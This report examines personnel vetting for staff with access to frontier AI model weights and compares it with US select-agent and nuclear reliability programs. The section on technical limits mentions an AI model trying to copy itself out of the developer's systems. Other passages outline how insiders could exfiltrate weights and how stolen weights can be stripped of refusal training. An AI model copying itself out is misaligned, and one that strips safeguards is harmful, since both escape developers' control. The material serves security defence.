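# Personnel vetting for staff with access to frontier model weights

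## Who can reach model weights, and what vetting is meant to prevent

Personnel vetting means checking people before and during employment to decide whether to trust them with something that could do great harm if they stole or misused it. Governments vet people who work with dangerous pathogens, nuclear materials or classified information. Companies that build the most capable AI models face a similar task, because a few sets of files on their servers, the model weights, hold most of the value of very expensive work.

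A model's weights are the numbers, usually many billions of them, that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, explains that building an equivalent model from scratch takes computing power, training data and a long list of engineering improvements. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, figures that leave out much of the cost of talent and infrastructure. A thief avoids the work and expense of development but still needs machines to run the model, at a cost that RAND put below half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief also needs some knowledge of the architecture, the arrangement of the model's parts, which the weights themselves may reveal.

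Someone who steals a copy of the weights also avoids the developer's safeguards. Sella Nevo, the first-named author of the RAND study, gave two reasons in a podcast interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. A developer can watch the queries customers send to its servers, but not those a thief runs on a private machine. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the weights can undo that with some further training. A stolen model becomes outdated as newer ones overtake it. Nevo thought this was relevant to a state that wants an economic lead, but of little comfort if the worry is that someone will use one particular model to do something terrible. None of this applies to weights already published, so vetting concerns only models that developers keep closed.

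### What counts as access

Weights access means the ability to read, copy or alter weights. Chatbot customers don't have this access, because they only send text to the developer's servers and get text back. However, researchers have used ordinary customer access to recover one component of several OpenAI models, and the experts RAND interviewed disagreed widely about whether anyone could extract a whole model that way. Vetting staff does not prevent this kind of extraction, since a customer can attempt it without any employee's involvement.

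It is hard to let people read model weights without also letting them copy them. An engineer with a small program that returns one weight per request can run it repeatedly until they have the whole model. RAND proposed that even authorized users work through software that the security team has checked for such loopholes, under a cap on how much data can leave, or in a room with no connection to outside networks. Altering a model is a separate risk, because someone who can change the training code or data can damage the model without taking anything out of the building.

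Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from a non-profit body called the SL5 Task Force, count four kinds of work as needing direct access to weights: training, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), inference (running the model) and interpretability research (studying what goes on inside it). The people who run and guard the machines come on top of those. In a typical developer the list looks roughly like this:

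- Training and fine-tuning engineers write the code that changes the weights, and they save copies as a run proceeds. Without special restrictions they can read, copy and alter.
- Inference engineers load finished weights onto the machines that serve customers. They need to move copies around but have little reason to change them.
- Interpretability researchers inspect the weights directly. RAND noted that popular software for this work, and for debugging, gives its users the full weights.
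- Infrastructure administrators manage storage, networks and accounts. They may have no professional interest in the weights at all, yet they can often copy any file and give themselves or others permission to do so.
- Security staff look after encryption keys, logs and access rules, so a disloyal one could hide the evidence as well as take the files.
- Contractors and outside vendors may hold permissions for a narrow task that reach further than the task requires.
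- Cloud and data-centre workers can touch the hardware. Encryption helps less here than one might expect, because someone with physical access can plant a device that waits for a legitimate user to log in.

Experts disagree on how many people should have access to model weights. Some whom RAND consulted insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a developer cuts that number to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's benchmark for a middling level of security would let 100 people run their own code on the weights with a cap on output, 50 people work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 people make copies. In practice, the number of people with access tends to grow. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on what personnel security can teach about AI, notes that employees who change jobs within an organization often keep their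 old permissions.

### Four kinds of insider

An insider is a person with authorized access who uses it, willingly or under pressure, to cause harm. Martin and Mercer sort known cases by characteristics such as whether the person meant harm, whether an outside party directed them, and whether they formed the intention before or after joining. For vetting, these distinctions give four kinds of people to worry about.

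An infiltrator takes the job as part of a plan. An intelligence service can train someone to be a strong applicant. Because many organizations select on similar criteria, the training can come long before the service picks a target. RAND calls this candidate placement. A cheaper version needs no trained spy. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, reports that applicants working for foreign states have sought remote IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated images, sometimes running "laptop farms" to get into company systems. It warns that conventional background checks may not stop them.

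The recruited or coerced employee joins in good faith and turns later. RAND describes approaches that are harder to notice than a foreign agent's open offer of money, which a loyal employee would refuse and report. The recruiter can pose as anyone and fit the story to the target's convictions, for example by telling an engineer who thinks AI is advancing too fast about a scheme to slow it down. Extortion can begin with a request for one small improper favour, such as copying a file, followed by a threat to expose it. A recruiter can also threaten the employee's family.

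The self-starter has no handler and acts for money, for a cause or out of a grievance. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists espionage, personal grievances and misguided ideology among the motives developers should expect. A self-starter may have been hostile from the first day, or may be an ordinary employee who became embittered over a pay dispute or a change in company policy.

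An unstable or careless employee either intends no harm or is in no condition to judge it. Illness, addiction or exhaustion can impair someone who passed every check when hired. Healthy employees can also be careless. RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to mistakes and poor security habits, such as plugging a USB stick found on the ground into a work computer to see whose it is. A careless employee falls outside the strict definition of an insider, but an outsider can still exploit their access.

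According to Martin and Mercer, most known insiders turned against their organizations after joining, and deliberate infiltration is less common. But that comparison covers only people who were caught, and well-prepared infiltrators are among the least likely to be caught. Martin and Mercer themselves call the evidence on insider risk flimsy.

The harm an insider can do depends at least as much on access as on motive. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for a national security program for AI, separates theft of AI systems from malicious modification and sabotage. Theft is the first concern with infiltrators and recruited employees, because a foreign intelligence service usually wants a secret copy of the model, though a state that fears a rival's model might prefer to sabotage it. Insiders who act on their own initiative are less predictable. They may take the weights to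 a competitor, publish them on principle, or corrupt a training run, as an intern allegedly did in an incident that *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes. Careless employees mostly make it easier for someone else to get in, or expose the weights by accident.

When a model leaks, unlike when it is stolen, everyone can get it and nobody can recall it. RAND counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had leaked irreversibly by early 2024, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented case of theft as of December 2025. That is weak reassurance, because a competent thief would leave the original in place and a victim would have reasons to keep quiet.

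### The steps of vetting

Vetting starts with a background investigation, which gathers facts about a person from records, references and interviews. Martin and Mercer list the usual contents: proof of identity, criminal records, confirmation of the applicant's qualifications and past jobs, and possibly a search for financial or psychological vulnerabilities and for ties to hostile groups. Adjudication is the separate decision to grant, refuse or withdraw access based on those findings. The same facts can lead to opposite decisions, since a conviction from twenty years ago may be an automatic bar under one set of rules and a minor consideration under another.

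Continuous vetting means checking staff after they have been given access. It includes alerts from public records, software that flags unusual behaviour on the company's systems, and confidential channels for colleagues to raise concerns. RAND recommends background checks for all employees and, for those who can reach the weights or other sensitive systems, extensive screening every six months. Colleagues may be the most useful source of warnings. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40 percent of cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour or changes in behaviour before the arrest. The figure covers only convicted employees, so it does not show how often colleagues notice similar things in people who have done nothing wrong.

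If a check turns up something serious, the organization withdraws access to the weights. It has to cancel accounts, keys and building passes at once, because a person who knows a decision is coming has a motive and an opportunity to copy files first. It need not dismiss the person, since a developer has plenty of work that does not involve the weights. The last step is an appeal, in which the person learns the grounds, as far as security allows, and contests them before someone other than the original adjudicator. Appeals correct errors and probably also make colleagues more willing to report a concern, if they can expect that a mistaken report will not end a career.

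An investigation at hiring is the only chance to stop an infiltrator before access begins. It can do very little about an engineer who is recruited three years later. If most insiders turn after joining, a developer that checks people only at hiring is checking too early to catch most of them.

### The five security levels

After interviewing 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, RAND defined five levels of protection for model weights, SL1 to SL5, each meant for a stronger adversary than the last. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop most professional hackers who attack opportunistically and with moderate effort. SL3 is meant for cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups and insiders such as disgruntled employees. SL4 should withstand most standard operations by the leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, which the top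 states can mount more than 100 times a year. SL5 is meant for the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority. Thiergart and colleagues describe one such operation as equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5 and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

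An insider's place on this scale depends on who is backing them. A resentful employee who acts alone is an SL3 problem, but one directed by a foreign intelligence service can draw on that service's skills and money, and so belongs with the adversaries of SL4 and SL5. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, leading developers have conceded that their current security cannot defend against such insiders.

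### Vetting and technical limits on access

Suppose a developer employs an infrastructure administrator who has no debts, no criminal record and excellent references, and who passes every six-monthly screening. This administrator can copy the weights to another server without anyone else's involvement. Vetting has made it less likely that this person will want to, but it does nothing to protect the weights if the vetters were wrong or if someone steals the administrator's password.

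Technical limits address that second problem. A developer can require two people to approve any copy, or cap the amount of data that leaves the machines. RAND's example of a cap is 1 gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, at which rate one person would need 1,000 months, or more than 80 years, to steal a 1-terabyte model. RAND warns that a compressed or partial copy may be good enough for a thief, and advises developers to plan as if the model were a tenth of its size or less. At a tenth of the size, one person would need about eight years, but 50 people working together would need two months, so RAND also wants a hard limit on the number of accounts. A cap also guards against an AI model trying to copy itself out. Thiergart and colleagues treat this as a distinct form of insider threat, and background checks on staff cannot address it.

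In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo gave a calculation that shows how vetting and access limits interact. If 50 employees have full read access and the chief executive is 98 percent confident that each won't steal the weights, the chance that all 50 stay honest is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent. That leaves nearly a two-thirds chance of a leak. More generally, with *n* people each trustworthy with probability *p*, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − *p*ⁿ. Vetting raises *p* and access limits reduce *n*. Cutting the group from 50 to 20 at the same level of trust lowers the risk to about 33 percent. Lowering it to 5 percent with all 50 would require about 99.9 percent confidence in each of them. Requiring two people to copy the weights would reduce the original risk to about 26 percent, even if any two disloyal employees could always find each other.

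The 2 percent is an illustration, not a measurement, and the calculation holds only if each person's loyalty is independent of everyone else's. It fails if one recruiter targets a whole team or one unpopular decision angers it. Still, the calculation suggests that vetting alone probably could not protect weights that many people can copy. Limits are not enough on their own either, because somebody has to write the code that enforces the cap, hold the keys and approve the exceptions. The draft standard from Thiergart and colleagues combines isolated enclaves that have a physical limit on outgoing data with sensitivity levels for staff, SenL-1 to SenL-5, that require deeper vetting as access grows.

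## Select agents: a fixed list of bars, then a judgement of suitability

Select agents are pathogens and toxins that the United States regulates because someone could use them as weapons. They include the bacterium that causes anthrax, the Ebola virus, the poison ricin, and pathogens that infect livestock or crops. The Departments of Health and Human Services (HHS) and Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which registers and inspects laboratories and approves the people who work there. According to its annual report for 2024, the program had 230 registered organizations and 8,902 people approved to handle the agents. Academic institutions made up 36 percent of the organizations and companies 17 percent, so much of the workforce is civilian. That makes the program a closer comparison for AI developers than a purely military one.

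Everyone with access to a select agent must pass a Security Risk Assessment, an FBI records check against a list of bars that Congress set by law. Laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents, known as Tier 1, must also judge whether each person is suitable. The records check was a response to the anthrax letters of 2001. The suitability requirement came after the FBI concluded that a government scientist with legitimate access had sent the letters.

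### Who needs approval

Under the federal regulations as of August 2026, a person has access to a select agent if they hold it or have the ability to gain possession of it (eCFR, *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments*). A technician with a key to the freezer therefore needs approval even if the job never involves opening it. A similar definition for model weights would cover an AI developer's infrastructure administrators.

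Cleaners and repair workers may enter without approval if an approved person escorts them the whole time. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* applies the same rule to anyone whose duties are so limited that they can never reach an agent.

The check also covers the people in charge. Under the wider regulations in eCFR, each laboratory must name a Responsible Official, who is accountable for its compliance and also needs approval. Anyone who owns half or more of a private company, or manages its work with select agents, needs approval too. Government agencies and public universities are exempt from the check on owners, but their scientists must still be checked. Hospital and diagnostic laboratories are exempt from the system when they find an agent in a patient's sample, provided they report it and, in most cases, destroy it or hand it over within seven days.

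Before anyone applies, the laboratory must decide that the person has a legitimate need to handle the agents, as 42 U.S.C. 262a requires (reprinted by FindLaw). Before the FBI looks at anyone, this requirement limits the number of people with access, which is one of the two factors in Nevo's calculation.

### The check, from form to appeal

The Responsible Official first adds the applicant to the laboratory's registration, and the government issues the applicant an identifying number. The applicant then fills in Form FD-961, which the Responsible Official reviews and signs. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments*, the laboratory sends the form and two fingerprint cards directly to the FBI's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group in West Virginia.

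FBI analysts search criminal, immigration, national security and other databases, according to an FBI presentation. They determine whether the applicant is a "restricted person", as Congress defined the term in 18 U.S.C. 175b, and send the result to HHS or the Department of Agriculture, which grants or refuses access. The departments have no discretion over the statutory bars, because the regulations require them to refuse every restricted person.

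PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §175b*, a reprint of the statute with a summary, lists nine categories of restricted person. The table shows them alongside the refusals in the program's 2024 report.

| Statutory bar | People refused in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Unlawful presence in the United States | 7 |
| Conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison | 6 |
| Unlawful use of a controlled substance | 3 |
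| Indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison | 1 |
| Adjudication as a "mental defective" (the statute's term) or committal to a mental institution | 1 |
| Flight from justice | 0 |
| Nationality of a state that sponsors terrorism, without US permanent residence, or work on behalf of such a state | 0 |
| Dishonourable discharge from the US military | 0 |
| Membership of a terrorist organization, or work on its behalf | 0 |

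The conviction bar depends on the maximum sentence the crime carries, so someone who received only a fine can still be a restricted person. The statute sets no time limit on the bar.

The government can also refuse access on grounds that require judgement. Under the rules in the eCFR, it may refuse someone whom a federal law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of committing a terrorist crime, being knowingly involved with a terrorist or violent organization, or being an agent of a foreign power. It may also refuse anyone if it decides that this is necessary to protect public health and safety. Officials can use this judgement only to refuse access, not to make an exception for a restricted person.

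Approval lasts at most three years. That is stricter than the statute, which requires laboratories to resubmit names at least every five years, but much looser than the screening every six months that RAND recommends for people with access to model weights. A scientist who visits another registered laboratory can ask the government to confirm the existing approval there, which avoids a second check. When a laboratory ends someone's access, it must immediately tell the government and give the reasons.

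A person who is refused has 180 days to appeal in writing to the HHS Secretary and must state the factual basis of the appeal. The Secretary's decision is final within the government. This procedure suits a records check because the most likely mistakes are factual, such as an outdated court record or a confusion between two people with the same name. It is little help to someone who accepts the facts but thinks they are irrelevant. In 2024, four people appealed and none succeeded.

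### How few people the check refuses

The program granted 4,210 approvals in 2024 and refused 18 people. It does not publish the number of applications, but judging by these figures, it refused about 1 in 235. The share of people refused is slightly higher, because someone who works at two laboratories can account for two approvals. Refusals ranged from 10 to 30 a year between 2015 and 2023, so the number in 2024 was normal.

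Such a low rate could mean that the check deters people. The list is public, and a person with a serious conviction has little reason to apply for a job that depends on passing it. Laboratories also screen applicants before they send in a form. The low rate could also mean that dangerous people apply and pass because nothing about them matches the list. The published figures do not show which explanation is right, but they show that the check mostly finds ordinary legal problems. The largest group refused is people in the country unlawfully, whom an employer's routine immigration paperwork should usually catch anyway.

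Laboratories reported no thefts of select agents in 2024 and nine losses, of which eight were record-keeping problems and one was material that the laboratory later recovered. These figures are encouraging, but they are little evidence of how well vetting works, because a scientist can take a trace of living bacteria and grow more elsewhere while leaving every vial in the inventory. A thief who copies model weights also leaves the original in place.

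### What a fixed list does well and what it misses

A records check takes little work because analysts compare a name and fingerprints with existing databases and don't have to interview the applicant, visit neighbours or assess the applicant's life history. In 2003, when the program was new, the FBI could already process about 1,200 applications a month. Checking a few hundred people with access to an AI developer's weights would add little to that workload.

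The list also leaves little room for discretion. A laboratory director cannot make an exception for a brilliant researcher who has a felony conviction, and an analyst who dislikes an applicant's politics or accent has no way to count it against them. Applicants can work out in advance whether they will pass. An inspection by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General credited the program with a clear standard for access. Under such a standard, two analysts who see the same records should reach the same answer, which is much harder to achieve when they must judge whether somebody seems reliable.

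The check is consistent, but it ignores most of what might lead a person to betray an employer. It does not consider debt, which makes people easier to bribe, or relatives abroad whom a foreign government could threaten. The only foreign ties on the statutory list are to terrorist organizations and to states that the US government has designated as sponsors of terrorism. Those states do not include China or Russia, so a Chinese or Russian scientist with a valid visa passes unless an agency already has grounds for suspicion. The check takes account of mental health only when there has been a formal ruling or committal, so it misses severe illness that has led to neither.

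If an AI developer could run this check on everyone with weights access, it would be a useful and inexpensive minimum, but it would stop few of the insiders that developers worry about most. An intelligence service training an infiltrator would choose someone without a criminal record, and employees who turn after being hired usually have no convictions either. The check would still exclude some people whose past suggests poor judgement, and it would make a stolen identity harder to use if the fingerprints led to a different name.

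### The anthrax letters and Bruce Ivins

In September and October 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to news organizations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Federal rules at the time mainly covered shipments of dangerous agents between laboratories, and no general rule required checks on the scientists who worked with the agents.

Congress responded within weeks with the USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001, which made it a crime for restricted persons to possess select agents. According to a committee report to the U.S. Congress, legislators extended the offence in 2002 to anyone who holds the agents without registration, and the penalties run to ten years in prison. The 2002 law, the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act, also created the present system of registration and FBI checks, which took effect the following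 year.

These laws were a sensible response to the risk that a terrorist or criminal might try to obtain anthrax. But the FBI concluded that the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, since 1980 and was authorized to handle the bacterium. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court tested the case. The Justice Department closed the investigation in 2010.

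Part of the FBI's evidence was a genetic match between mutations in the mailed spores and a flask in Ivins's care. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed this work in *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation of the 2001 Anthrax Letters* (2011). It found that the genetic results were consistent with the flask as the source but did not prove it, and that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the spores came from. It took no position on Ivins's guilt. The FBI also relied on other evidence, including the unusual number of late nights he spent in the laboratory shortly before the mailings.

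Ivins kept working with select agents for several years after the FBI check took effect in 2003, which he could not lawfully have done without passing it. If the FBI was right that he sent the letters, he passed a check that Congress created because of them. He had no conviction that would have barred him, and a database search was unlikely to find anything else.

A federal court allowed the Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel, a group of psychiatrists and other specialists, to study Ivins's sealed psychiatric records. In *The Amerithrax Case* (2010), the panel reported that he had a long history of mental illness when the Army institute hired him, and that his past conduct, including break-ins at sorority houses, should have disqualified him from a security clearance. His medical records contained information about this conduct, and the panel concluded that the Army could have found it before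 2001 if anyone had pursued it.

The panel read the records with hindsight, after the FBI had named Ivins, and its chairman, the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff, had long advised the FBI. Many people with a history of psychiatric treatment do sensitive work for decades without harming anyone, so a diagnosis alone would have been poor grounds for exclusion. The break-ins are stronger evidence, because they were deliberate acts that most employers would want to know about. They also show the limits of a records check, which finds only crimes that somebody has reported and recorded.

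### The argument over a national reliability program

After Ivins's death, officials considered whether everyone who handles select agents should join a national reliability program, modelled on the schemes that repeatedly assess people who work with nuclear weapons. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a government advisory committee of outside experts, recommended against such a program in *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009).

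The board objected to a formal national reliability program mainly because it found little evidence that the program's tools, such as psychological tests, can identify the rare scientist who will misuse a pathogen. Such a program would also be expensive, and the board expected intrusive monitoring to drive good researchers away from work on dangerous diseases. Losing them would harm security as well as science, because they develop the vaccines and treatments a country would need after an attack. The board preferred to strengthen what laboratories already did, with more careful hiring, leaders who took an interest in security, and a culture in which scientists felt responsible for raising concerns about one another. It also suggested shortening the list of select agents or dividing it by risk, so that the strictest precautions would apply to fewer people.

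The board's well-founded doubts about prediction apply mostly to tests. An employer can telephone a previous supervisor, follow up a strange answer on a medical form or notice that colleagues have become afraid of someone without using a validated psychological test. The Ivins case suggested that such steps could have uncovered a good deal. It also gave reason to doubt that laboratories would take them voluntarily, since a well-funded Army institute had not.

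The government settled on a compromise. In July 2010 President Obama signed Executive Order 13546, which required officials to identify the most dangerous agents and created a panel of federal experts to advise on security. The panel recommended that laboratories with these agents assess their staff before and during access. The resulting Federal Register rule, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012), reserved Tier 1 for agents that present the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and could cause mass casualties or devastating effects on the economy, critical infrastructure or public confidence. It divided agents by risk without creating a national program, as the NSABB wanted, and imposed a legal duty to vet staff for the agents that most worried supporters of tighter vetting.

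### Suitability for Tier 1 agents

Tier 1 includes anthrax, plague, Ebola, smallpox and foot-and-mouth disease. In 2024, 119 of the 230 registered organizations had permission to hold at least one Tier 1 agent, so the stricter rules apply to about half of them. People who work with these agents must first pass the FBI check like everyone else. According to the current text of 42 CFR 73.11 in eCFR, the laboratory's security plan must then provide for:

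- an assessment of each person's suitability before they get access;
- continuing monitoring of their suitability afterwards;
- self-reporting and peer-reporting of anything that could affect a person's ability to work safely with the agents or protect them from theft;
- training in how to report a concern and in what the laboratory will do about it.

The regulation does not define suitability or specify what should disqualify someone. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* leaves each laboratory to design a scheme for its own conditions, within the limits of employment and privacy law. For the assessment before access, the program notes that an employer may already have much of the necessary information on file, including a person's criminal, work and education history. For continuing assessment, it advises laboratories to build on resources they already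 have.

The flexibility lets institutions fit the process to their size. A university department of twelve people who all know each other can rely on a conversation with a supervisor, where a large company would need a formal committee. A laboratory can also consider context. It might decide that a researcher with heavy debts from a child's medical treatment is no risk, or that one who has begun falsifying records should lose access immediately, before any court or database is involved.

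But the laboratory is judging its own staff, often people whose grants and publications it depends on. A director has no power over the FBI check but can persuade a suitability committee to change its mind. Outside supervision does little to correct this. According to the program's *FAQ* on suitability, inspectors read the security plan and any records and interview staff. At a minimum, they look for a formal description of the scheme and evidence that everyone concerned has enrolled and been trained. Such an inspection can show that a scheme exists, but not easily that its decisions are sound. The 2024 annual report gives the number of people the FBI check excluded but not the number laboratories found unsuitable, so outsiders cannot tell whether suitability assessments have ever kept a dangerous person away from an agent.

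Peer reporting is the part of the scheme most likely to catch someone who changes after joining, but it depends on people's willingness to speak. A scientist who admits to depression or a drinking problem risks losing access, and therefore being unable to do the job. Colleagues know this and may keep quiet out of kindness. Laboratories must also give staff the numbers of two government hotlines for anonymous reports about safety and security. Together, the hotlines received one report in 2024 and no more than five in any year since 2015. Perhaps people prefer to raise concerns inside the laboratory, and there are no public statistics on those reports. Even so, with nearly 9,000 approved people, an anonymous telephone line does not seem to produce many warnings by itself.

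The Tier 1 rules use access controls as well as judgement. Only people with specific approval may enter outside normal hours, a precaution directly relevant to the late nights in the Ivins case. At least three physical barriers must separate the public from the agents. But the security rules do not require two people to be present when someone handles a Tier 1 agent, so a trusted scientist can still work alone during the day.

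An AI developer could adopt the suitability scheme now, because it requires only the employer's own procedures. The developer could not copy the FBI check, which Congress authorized only for select agents. A developer acting alone would therefore rely on its own judgement of suitability, without the FBI's check against a fixed list of bars.

Access rules are stricter for smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions of people before vaccination eradicated it. Anyone who can reach the virus alone must pass the FBI check and the suitability assessment, and must also hold a Top Secret security clearance, which is granted by the government rather than the laboratory. The clearance investigation covers matters the records check omits, including a person's finances and foreign contacts.

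## Nuclear work: repeated tests of reliability

The FBI can leave three years between checks on a scientist who works with select agents. The US Department of Energy (DOE), which builds and maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has a Human Reliability Program that annually reassesses the people who handle them and tests them for drugs and alcohol without warning. Such programs assume that illness, drinking, debt or grief can make a trustworthy person unreliable, and that the people nearby will often notice before any sign of it appears in a database.

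### Jobs in the Human Reliability Program

The program mostly covers jobs that bring someone close to a nuclear explosive or to large quantities of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, according to the July 2026 text of the rules in eCFR's *Human Reliability Program*. It includes people who guard or transport these items and people who know the weak points in the protection of shipments. A site can also nominate other jobs whose holders could seriously damage national security.

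Before nominating an extra job for reliability testing, managers must check whether stricter physical or administrative controls would make the testing unnecessary, and adopt those controls if practicable. An AI developer could make the same check before giving anyone direct access to weights.

Everyone in the program must already hold a Q clearance, DOE's counterpart to a Top Secret clearance. DOE can still refuse to certify someone because of a concern that its clearance staff have resolved in that person's favour.

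### The yearly reviews

DOE must recertify each person at least every 12 months, after four reviews:

- The supervisor reports any concerns from personal knowledge. DOE's list of warning signs includes arrests, deceit, recurring financial irresponsibility, hostility towards colleagues, moodiness and unusual stress.
- A physician examines the person with a written analysis of the job's tasks to hand, and a psychologist interviews them. Candidates also take a psychological test, which they repeat every third year.
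- A personnel security specialist goes through the person's security file.
- A management official considers the supervisor's and doctors' findings together with the results of drug and alcohol tests.

The site's senior federal manager, or someone that manager designates, then decides. Some positions also require a counterintelligence evaluation, which may include a polygraph (lie-detector) test. Under the rules, officials must resolve any doubt against the individual.

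Everyone takes at least one random drug test and one random alcohol test a year, and must appear within two hours of being notified. A person whose breath test shows an alcohol concentration of 0.02 percent, a quarter of the usual American limit for drivers, goes home and stays off program duties for 24 hours. People with nuclear explosive duties may not drink in the eight hours before a scheduled shift. Anyone who has used a hallucinogen in the past five years is ineligible.

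Between reviews, members must tell the program's medical staff at once about any physical or mental condition that needs medication or treatment. They must also report worrying behaviour by other members. After five consecutive days of sick leave, they must see a program doctor or psychologist in person before returning to normal duties.

This much medical attention makes sense for people who work beside a warhead, because a drunk or suicidal technician could cause a disaster without intending to. An impaired engineer at an AI company is more likely to make a security mistake than to steal the weights, so drug tests would achieve less there. The supervisor's yearly review would be more useful to an AI company, because resentment and sudden changes in behaviour matter in any job with dangerous access. None of the four reviews is well suited to finding a healthy, sober and popular employee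 who works for a foreign intelligence service. DOE depends mainly on the clearance investigation and the counterintelligence evaluation to find such people.

The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a rule issued in May 2026, would have made the program's regulations expire after five years unless the department extended them. Most of the other regulations on the list would have had only one year. The department withdrew the rule on July 9 after adverse comments, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), but a companion proposal with the same aim could still lead to expiry dates.

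### Temporary removal and the way back

A supervisor who reasonably believes that someone is unreliable must take them off program duties immediately. The person may not enter areas that hold nuclear material, even under escort, and the supervisor must notify the management official within 24 hours. The person must receive written notice within five business days of the official's own removal order.

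Under the eCFR text, temporary removal is a precaution, not a finding that the person is unfit, and is not in itself a reason to cut pay or benefits. Supervisors therefore have less reason to hesitate before removing someone. An AI developer could likewise promise that losing access to weights will not by itself reduce a person's pay.

Most ways for a removed person to be reinstated come before a final decision. The management official can reinstate the person after investigating, or the certifying official can keep the removal in place while the person completes treatment or an assessment. Someone who returns after drug or alcohol rehabilitation faces unannounced follow-up tests for three years.

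If the site manager instead revokes the certification, the person has 20 working days to ask the manager to reconsider or to request a hearing before an administrative judge. At the hearing, they may bring a lawyer, call witnesses and cross-examine. They must show that the decision was clearly erroneous or that extraordinary circumstances justify recertification, and the judge will not consider evidence that they have reformed since the decision. Either side can then ask a DOE under secretary for a final ruling. This process gives people far more opportunity to argue their case than the written appeal for select agents.

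### The military program and the fear of removal

The armed forces run an older scheme, the Personnel Reliability Program, for people who guard, maintain or control nuclear weapons. It also combines a security investigation with a medical review and continuing observation. The main difference is that a military commander usually certifies the people in the unit and can suspend or decertify them. The commander sees these people at work and, unlike a civilian employer, has authority over most parts of their lives.

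The best-known decertification figures are decades old and come from Herbert Abrams, a Stanford physician who studied the program. He reported about 5,000 decertifications in most years from 1975 to 1983, in a force of somewhat more than 100,000 people. The number fell below 4,000 in 1984. Drug abuse accounted for a large share. Other reasons included alcohol abuse, negligence, criminal convictions, mental or physical conditions and poor attitude.

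That amounts to removing nearly one person in 20 each year, whereas the select agent program refused about one in 235 in 2024. The two figures measure different things, since the first counts removals from a young military workforce and the second counts refusals of scientists who had mostly been through a laboratory's own hiring process. Still, a reliability program clearly removes many people whom a records check would pass. Probably very few of them would ever have misused a weapon, though the number is unknown. Commanders mostly removed people for ordinary misconduct and poor health, which is a reasonable way to prevent accidents but provides little evidence about sabotage.

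Critics have long argued that such programs discourage people from seeking help. A missile officer who sees a counsellor about depression may be taken off duty the same day, and the colleagues covering the shifts will ask why. Avoiding the doctor can seem safer for the officer's career. The program then misses the information it most needs, and an illness that treatment might have resolved gets worse. The incentive to avoid help is clear, but the size of its effect is uncertain because nobody can count the people who never made an appointment.

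After an exam-cheating scandal among Air Force missile officers, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel ordered two reviews of the nuclear forces in 2014. The reviews criticized the reliability program's administrative burden and an inspection culture that demanded flawless records. A unit under this pressure may spend its time checking medical paperwork when it should be asking whether someone is coping. DOE's promise on pay reduces the fear of removal but can't eliminate it, because a person who permanently loses certification may have to change careers.

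### Power plants, where the employer decides

The company that operates a civilian nuclear power plant decides whom to trust there. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, tells the company what to check and inspects its program. These rules are probably the closest model for an AI developer, since they make a private employer responsible for judging its own staff under government supervision.

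The main regulation, 10 CFR 73.56 (eCFR, *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*), requires high assurance that anyone with unescorted access is trustworthy and reliable. The company that runs the plant verifies identity and recent employment, checks credit history, asks about character and reputation, and arranges a psychological assessment. Staff must report their own arrests, and the company trains everyone to notice and report worrying behaviour.

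Under a companion regulation, 10 CFR 73.57, the company sends a person's fingerprints to the NRC, which obtains the person's criminal record from the FBI and passes it to the company. Congress had to authorize this exchange. The company may not refuse access solely because of an arrest that ended in acquittal or dismissal, or an arrest more than a year old whose outcome is unknown. It must also give the person a chance to correct the record.

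A reviewing official at the company then weighs everything. The process has no equivalent of the nine bars for select agents, so the official might accept a ten-year-old conviction for theft in one case and refuse someone with no convictions who lied about a previous job. A person who is refused learns the reasons and can ask for a review by someone at the company who had no part in the decision. DOE's process offers an outside judge, which better protects an employee who has fallen out with management.

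Companies recheck criminal and credit records every five years for most people, and every three for those in the most sensitive jobs. The three-year group includes security supervisors, people who can grant others access, and the plant's computer network administrators. An AI developer that copied this list would start with its infrastructure administrators and the security staff who manage permissions.

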